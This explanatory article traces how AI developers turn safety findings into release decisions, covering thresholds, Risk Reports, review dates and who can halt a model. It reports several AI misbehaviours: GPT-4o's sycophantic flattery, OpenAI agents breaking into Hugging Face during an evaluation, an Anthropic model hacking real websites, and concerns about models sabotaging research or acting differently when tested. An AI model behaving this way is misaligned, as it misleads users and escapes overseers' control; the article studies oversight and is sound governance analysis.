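# From safety findings to company decisions: owners, review dates and stop-deployment rules in AI development

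## What lies between a safety finding and a decision about a model?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for unsafe behaviour and for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each test, called an evaluation, is a structured attempt to measure what a model can do or tends to do. Safety findings come from these evaluations, and also from research studies, systems that monitor a model in use, and incidents. A finding changes nothing until somebody with authority acts on it, for example by delaying a release or stopping a training run.

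Since 2023, many developers have published rules for getting from a finding to a decision. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks, and each sets out a company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes these documents as outlining how a company determines that a model has reached a high-risk level of capability, and which assessments and protective measures follow.

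### One finding, followed through a company

Suppose a developer is partway through training a new model. (The company, test and numbers are invented.) Its biology team recruits forty volunteers with some undergraduate science and asks each to plan a harmless laboratory task that resembles one stage of making a known biological weapon. Twenty may use only the web, and the other twenty may also use the model. Expert graders pass five of the web-only plans and eleven of the plans written with the model's help.

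The measurement behind a safety finding can be misleading. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions looks less able than it is, so a careful team tests a version without the refusals and gives it good tools. The result may still be too low. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company frameworks by METR, a non-profit that studies and tests frontier models, quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Worse, the team may never have thought to run the relevant test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that a framework should estimate the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability or fails to notice that a model has reached it, and that almost none of the public frameworks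 do.

Next, somebody has to work out what eleven against five means. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still turn up by chance about one time in ten. A written plan is also far from a working weapon. But the model is still in training and will probably improve. Scientists could honestly disagree about whether the result is a warning or noise. Their interpretation affects a safety claim, which is a statement that later decisions rely on, such as "this model cannot give serious help with biological weapons". If the team only writes "inconclusive, repeat with more people" in its own notes, the finding does not reach the people who are planning the release based on that claim.

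If the team passes the finding on, the company compares it with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger protection or a halt. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. The threshold has no number for "meaningful". The web-only volunteers also used today's web, including any AI tools they found there, so the test may understate the model's advantage over 2021 tools. One of the deployment rules at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. That rule is far easier to check, but it covers only the questions in the benchmark and measures the model's willingness to answer more than its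 ability.

When a threshold leaves room for judgement, much depends on whether the company must show that a model is dangerous before acting, or must act unless it can rule the danger out. Evidence from forty volunteers does very little to show danger, but it is probably enough to bring the stronger protections into force if the company must rule danger out. OpenAI took the cautious reading in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

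When a model crosses a threshold, the next step is to examine the safeguards: filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring, and protection of the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model elsewhere. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help with bioweapons. The developer needs to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help, and that nobody can steal the weights. If it cannot prevent such misuse, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

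So a single finding involves at least two teams. In the invented company, the misuse team reports that its filter stops 97% of test attacks, the security team reports on its own controls, and both reports are accurate. But nobody owns the claim that the risk is acceptable with the filter and the security controls in place. An owner is a named person who answers for a claim and must act when it stops being true. A safety case can at least bring the teams' findings together. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the release of any model that has reached a threshold, and an "appropriate governance function" inside the company must first find it adequate.

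The next step is sign-off. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can find the safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A finding can reach this stage intact, well explained and with an owner, and still have no effect, because nothing obliges anyone to act on it. A stop rule, a condition fixed in advance under which training or deployment halts, removes some of that discretion. If the company goes ahead, it will usually publish a system card with the model, which describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. Outsiders often learn of a finding from the system card, after the company has already made the decision it bore on.

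Release exposes the model to far more people than forty volunteers. Some of them will look for a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past the safeguards, and monitoring is partly meant to catch these attempts. If monitoring catches a successful one, an engineer might block the prompt the same afternoon. The 97% figure may now be wrong, along with everything that rests on it, but the engineer's job was to block the prompt, not to revisit the figure. On paper, Google DeepMind's framework covers this situation, since monitoring after release can lead to a change in the safety case, and material changes go back for review.

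Evidence also ages when nothing goes wrong. New tools and better prompting can raise what an unchanged model is able to do, and further training changes the model itself. Companies have set quite different clocks for looking again:

| Company | What prompts a fresh look |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least every six months, for a first-pass assessment |
| Naver (a South Korean internet company) | Quarterly as a goal, sooner if performance has grown sixfold |
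| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| Anthropic (version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced) | A fourfold rise in effective compute on relevant tests, or six months of accumulated improvements such as fine-tuning |

All four entries come from METR. Microsoft's rule works as a review date, by which someone must re-examine the claim, while Google DeepMind's is a review trigger, an event that reopens it. A trigger can prompt a review after a sudden jump in capability that a scheduled review would miss, but someone has to notice the event. For Google DeepMind, this means running more capability tests to find out whether the fuller assessment is due.

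### Which decision is at stake?

Because the biology team's finding arrived in the middle of training, the company had several options. It could pause the training run, finish training but keep its own staff from using the model, or let staff use it and hold back the public release. If the finding had come after release, the company would have had to decide whether to restrict the product or withdraw it. Anthropic's version 2.2 included such steps, from blocking some responses or substituting a weaker model in one subject area to taking the model out of service. These steps do little once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people already have copies.

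A company deploys a model internally when its own staff and systems use it, and externally when it releases the model to customers or the public. Many safety rules began with external deployment, as they do for cars and children's toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains why the comparison is poor. Thieves can take the weights of a model that no customer has ever used, and an employee can misuse it. The model may also pursue unintended goals during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of this. Training is also the hardest step to undo. A company can take a model offline or tell its staff to stop using it, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them.

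Internal use is also often less protected than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research that a public release brings. It may also lack a clear moment for testing, since a company can keep adjusting an internal system without ever issuing a new version. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. A rule that begins at public release would then miss the period when a model's abilities are newest and least understood.

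In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that involved no public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and a safety review that a model must pass to move from one to the next. This is the company's own description of its practice. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, which does not commit the group to reviewing each one.

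Public release has some merit as a checkpoint because it happens on a known day and outsiders can see whether it has happened. Training has no such obvious moment, so a company has to choose when during the run to stop and test. METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but thinks companies and outside testers have relied on it too heavily.

### Where the practice came from

The companies' own promises covered training from the beginning. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlighted the company's commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever their capabilities exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A week after the policy was published, METR, then called ARC Evals, said that any such policy should include limits on capability, a plan for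 what to do on reaching them, and a way for others to verify that the company keeps its word. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Governments quickly took up the idea. Before its summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December.

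The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two signatories from the United Arab Emirates. Under the full text, published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, to assess how close its models were to those thresholds, and to publish a framework before the following summit in France. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if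 they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

That promise also covers training, which makes it stronger than many readers would expect from a voluntary document. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges for itself whether it has stayed below them. The signatories also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities, but they don't have to name anyone or set a date for reviewing a given model. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

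Legal requirements followed in 2025. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December (Kwon and Casper). The Californian law makes part of the voluntary practice mandatory by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. It also covers the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

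Meanwhile, the companies have kept rewriting their rules. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026. A finding and the decision about it may therefore fall under different versions of the same policy.

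## How do evaluation results reach the people who decide?

The biology team in the invented company ended its study with forty graded plans. An executive deciding on a release will probably read a report that specialists have compiled from many such studies, rather than any of the plans themselves. The specialists have to choose which results to include, how strongly to word their doubts and what to put in the summary.

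### What goes into Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic collects its findings in periodic Risk Reports, where it assesses the risks of its models and explains its decisions to proceed. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks their colleagues, and usually trusted outside experts, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and points that need more evidence. The report and the available feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Once they have approved the report, they share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that has powers over the board.

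Sending the criticism along with the report is a sensible precaution. Anthropic may use the feedback to improve the text, and the revised version no longer shows where the argument was weak. Someone who also has the critics' comments can check whether the drafters answered an objection or only reworded the passage. But the policy doesn't require the drafters to answer objections, and the outside experts' comments aren't on its list of what the board and the LTBT receive.

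Anthropic tried out this kind of review in 2025, with a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic (2025) asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR to criticise the report, and published both reviews with it. No decision depended on the result, because Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. Anthropic wanted to practise for a later case in which a decision would depend on the review. The pilot also showed that careful review can be slow. The report covered evidence up to 20 August, and Anthropic finalised it 67 days later, on 26 October. Under the current policy, a Risk Report must describe the company as it stood no more than 30 days before publication.

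The policy sets out what each report has to contain:

| Part of the report | What Anthropic must set out |
|---|---|
| Facts | How it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and what they are; test results and other evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour; the safeguards in place and how well they work; anything else material to the analysis |
| Risk analysis | The risk that remains from each threat after safeguards; whether it believes a model has crossed a capability threshold; the overall risk; whether the benefits justify that risk, and why; plans for further monitoring |
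| Review of the past | Notable changes or lapses in safeguards since the last report; decisions to use certain models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable; missed safety goals |
| Comparison with competitors, in some cases | How its models and safeguards compare with others'; how the comparison affected the assessment; the benefits of going on; what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation |

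The last part applies only if Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole imposes a high risk, and defends going ahead partly by citing marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what other developers' models already impose. Even then, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests can miss new risks, and that the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The change lets the specialists use better tests as they appear, but it also lets them choose their evidence after seeing the results. The internal critics therefore need to ask which tests the drafters ran but left out of their argument.

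Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* illustrates the kind of argument executives have to judge. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is built on eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, two rated "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately reassuring lines of evidence can add up to strong reassurance if they are independent, but to much less if a single mistake, such as failing to notice that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, would undermine several of them.

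The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, points out that Anthropic accepts that many of the report's later claims would fail if the first were false. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. He has a point about the individual claims, but the doubts did affect the overall rating. The claims taken together implied a "very low" risk, and Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because of its uncertainty. The report runs to 186 pages, including an executive summary of about four, so a busy reader may come away with the rating and little sense of which claim it depends on.

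### Reports at OpenAI and alerts at Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the evidence between two documents. A Capabilities Report compiles test results on what a model can do, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which protections block each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. Anthropic introduced a similar pair of reports in 2024, but now covers both subjects in a single Risk Report.

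OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company uses test scores to judge a model's risk. OpenAI first runs tests that take few enough resources to repeat on many models. These measure proxies for the real danger, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached a new level of risk. A low score on some of these tests can help rule out the danger. A high score doesn't prove the danger exists, so OpenAI then considers evidence that takes more time and resources to gather, such as attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour and studies by outside testers. People make the final determination, which is a "holistic judgment".

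Before deployment, OpenAI must also write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Someone who receives a worrying result a month later could then compare it with those conditions instead of reconstructing the original argument.

Google DeepMind can pass on a warning before anyone has to decide that a model is dangerous. Its framework defines critical capability levels, and its staff run early-warning tests with alert thresholds below those levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyber capability. According to Google's technical report, the model had not reached the critical level, but a later version might do so within months. The company responded by testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google has to accept some false alarms in exchange for the early warning, and the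 alert covers only the abilities that the tests measure.

### What happened to the warnings about GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

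OpenAI's automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. In a small A/B test, some users received the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new one seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, an exercise OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

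OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the model. But none of the tests before launch tracked sycophancy, so the testers who felt uneasy about the update had no measurement to support their concern and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these subjective remarks. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

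The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals during training. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then took user approval, which had probably helped cause the fault, as a sign that the model was fine.

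By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules on what can block a launch. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It now promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a release, and to act on rough measurements or expert impressions even when an A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some releases. These changes give testers' unease a formal role in launch decisions that it lacked in April. They don't specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly, so the effect of a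 vague warning will still depend on how seriously somebody takes it. OpenAI also didn't identify in its account who weighed the evidence the first time.

### Findings that never start the journey

The GPT-4o testers' doubts reached the people deciding, but sometimes there is no finding to pass on because nobody switched on the system that would have produced it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) points to a case that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases without screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans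 for.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers could have seen a suspicious conversation only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic's previous Risk Report dates from February 2026, when the filters were still off. Better drafting or sharper internal critics might not have helped, because both rely on what the company has recorded.

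Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided the model recognised the dangerous conversations, but the company had still gone eleven months without checking.

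Mowshowitz describes a similar lapse in an Anthropic evaluation. The model had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI in July 2026 prompted a large review of old records. The August report also disclosed unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and several training mistakes. Mowshowitz, at first sceptical of Risk Reports, was glad that Anthropic chose to reveal so much. The duty to review past lapses brought these failures to the attention of executives and the board, but too late to affect the earlier decisions.

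A weakness in a test does less damage when the testers disclose it. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The scores may therefore have been too low. Anthropic had disclosed the omission in its internal Capability Report, so readers could allow for it. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

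### Ways around management

The routes described so far depend on managers and specialists passing a finding upwards, but Anthropic also has a few that don't. Its policy requires it to share the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, the rule covered all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and because some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share widely.

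An awkward result is harder to bury when 200 employees can compare the full evidence with the public version. Anthropic counts on this, and notes in the policy that these employees could object if the public version left out too much for an outsider to judge its conclusions. For an earlier Risk Report under the same policy, Anthropic showed its Stress-Testing Team the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. How well the 200 employees can serve as a check depends heavily on who they are, and the policy doesn't specify how the company picks them. They are also entitled only to the final text, so an employee who spots a missing test may be too late to influence the decision, although the objection can still affect the next one.

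Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its policy can report this, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. In a February 2026 update to staff, it added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

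The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, substantiated or not, so management cannot keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it. The protection is weaker for urgent matters, because Anthropic must notify the board promptly only after it has determined that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Unless the complaint concerns the RSO, the company's own investigators may be the ones who decide this.

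The channel's purpose is also narrower than its name might suggest. Suppose a scientist thinks the Risk Report's interpretation of an ambiguous biology study is too optimistic. Nobody has necessarily broken a rule, so the disagreement belongs in the internal feedback, which goes to the executives whose plans it might upset. The board and the LTBT should see it too, but only after the executives have approved the report. The LTBT also receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, which could let it ask questions earlier. At OpenAI, possible safety incidents can come to light through employee reports, automated monitoring, user complaints and the press. The company's incident plan then governs how staff assess the severity and which internal teams they notify.

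### How well the evidence supports the conclusions

A finding can reach everyone who should see it and still be too weak to support the company's conclusion. METR has examined this problem in a series of reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reviews cover only one company, but they go further into the evidence than a reader of published documents can.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February 2026 report, particularly whether Anthropic's models could take over much of the work of AI research. METR used its own earlier measurements of how long a software task Claude models can complete, along with the public report and system card, early results from a coding benchmark, and a supplementary document that Anthropic had not published. It found that the models scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for those tests to be informative.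 Anthropic had therefore based its conclusion about capability, and so its conclusion about risk, primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff.

Sixteen people is a very small sample for a claim of this size. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all sixteen had given the same answer, up to about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed (at the usual 95% confidence level). The sixteen also work for the company whose plans depend on the answer. But people who use a model every day may notice limits that a saturated test cannot reveal. Anthropic had already acknowledged, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, that ruling out that the model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

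METR wrote two reviews for the August report, with very different levels of access. One, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it cannot easily discover that a test went wrong or that the drafters left one out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

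The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They therefore supported Anthropic's overall rating more than one of the steps behind it. An early warning is supposed to prompt action while the danger is still small, as the cyber alert did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it loses much of its value if experts with the same data can't agree whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

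METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is a broader study of how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers have to take METR's word for most of its reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. In response, METR listed, as fully as possible, which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

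## Who decides, and who can overrule the decision?

Suppose the chief executive of the invented company reads the biology study and the critics' objections, and still wants to release the model on schedule. The outcome then depends on whether anyone else must agree, whether anyone can reverse the decision, and whether those people hear of it before or after the release.

In almost any company the board can dismiss the chief executive, so in theory it can stop a release. OpenAI's board used that power in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman because it believed he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that can object only by firing the chief executive will rarely object, so it matters whether a company's rules also let someone block a single model or decision.

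The table below shows how six companies assign these powers on paper. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI draw on a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The comparison used documents from 2025 or earlier, which the companies may have since replaced.

| Company | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can overrule | Who must hear of it | Can anyone halt a release against the chief executive's wishes? |
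|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff specialists, with comments from internal critics | The chief executive and the RSO | Nobody in ordinary cases; the board and the LTBT must both approve when marginal risk plays a major role | The board and the LTBT | Probably the RSO; the board or the LTBT in marginal-risk cases |
| OpenAI | The SAG | The chief executive or a designate | The board | The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" | Yes: the board, and by some accounts the committee alone |
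| Google DeepMind | Nobody named | "Appropriate" governance bodies, with three councils as examples | Nobody named | Nobody named | Unclear |
| Meta | Research and product teams, sometimes with a wider review group | A leadership team, members not named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | General board oversight | Nobody named | Nobody named |
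| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for training or release. The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and makes judgement calls about how to interpret it.

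On a natural reading, the chief executive and the RSO must both agree to a release, so the RSO could block one that the chief executive wanted. But the policy doesn't say what happens if they disagree, who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them. If the chief executive can dismiss the RSO, the RSO may lose the post the first time they block a release. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than a compliance manager and knows the models well, but he also has a large stake in the company's success and helps lead the research he is supposed to restrain.

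The board and the LTBT normally see a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 2.2 of the policy was stricter because decisions went to the board and the LTBT before the company proceeded. The difference may be only a few days, but a director who learns of a decision beforehand can still ask for a delay.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model, so some models are released between reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy sets out steps for informing the board and the LTBT about Risk Reports, but no equivalent steps for these separate analyses.

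The order changes when an argument from marginal risk plays a "major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so each has a veto. A second check is sensible here because executives under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive. But a report that relies only "partly" on marginal risk needs no extra approval, and the policy doesn't specify who judges when "partly" has become "major". In practice, it may well be the executives who would otherwise decide alone.

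The LTBT's strongest power is indirect, through its choice of directors. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, could choose and remove a share of the directors that would eventually reach a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy itself, and the board only has to consult the LTBT before approving them, so the LTBT cannot block a change to the rules that give it a veto over reviewers.

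### Advice and override at OpenAI

OpenAI's main advisory body is the Safety Advisory Group, which has a chair but no vote on the final decision. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework gives the group three options for a planned release. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions or additions that would be enough. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designate, then decides.

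Leadership can also decide without involving the group. Under the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by withholding its advice. This rule is reasonable when a danger appears suddenly and nobody should have to wait for a meeting, but the framework already has a fast track for urgent risks, and leadership can bypass the group even for decisions that don't make a model safer.

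The same leadership appoints the members and chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for one year, after which leadership decides whether to reappoint them, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could change its membership within a year without openly overruling it. The advice still carries some weight, because OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. Ignoring a clear warning would leave a record that colleagues could find.

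OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework seems to set a firmer rule: if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model without further protections. But for details of who decides, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which lets leadership accept remaining risk. The two rules are easiest to reconcile if "acceptable" means whatever leadership accepts. OpenAI names no individuals as legally responsible. One subsidiary is responsible for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for compliance in the European Union. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes, but the document doesn't specify whether they could stop a release.

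The stronger check on the chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The first version of the committee, set up in mid-2024, included Altman and could only make recommendations. In September 2024, Engadget reported that a new committee without him would have the power to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Fortune (2025) described a panel of four with authority to halt any release it found unsafe, for dangers ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

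The Preparedness Framework is more guarded, letting the committee review decisions and demand information but giving the board the power to reverse a decision. In a dispute, a committee that can act alone could stop a release in an afternoon, while one that has to persuade the full board might lose the vote or run out of time. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safety reviews doesn't settle whether the committee has that power itself. It makes oversight by the SSC optional, using the same "may" that it applies to review by the SAG.

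A committee also needs members who are willing to object. In September 2026 the committee gained Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Given these views, he is unlikely to approve everything put before him, but he has only one vote.

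All these bodies depend on staff to produce their evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, the SAG would keep its formal role but would have to get its evidence from elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that September, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained why. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited the company for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The episode shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model. It is much weaker evidence that anyone there can overrule Altman, because there is no sign that he wanted to release the model and was overruled.

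### Companies that leave the decision-maker vague

Google DeepMind lists possible decision-makers without choosing between them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The Future of Life Institute's comparison notes that these names come from version 2.0 of the framework. The company's requirement that an "appropriate governance function" approve a safety case is no more specific. It makes sense for a company of Google's size to send different problems to different experts, but this freedom would also let managers pick the council most likely to agree with them. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the framework is working, so it could end up reviewing its own approvals.

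Under Meta's July 2025 framework, a leadership team can approve a release, halt it or require more tests after staff have assessed the remaining risk. The framework doesn't identify who is on the team or give anyone else the power to reverse its decision.

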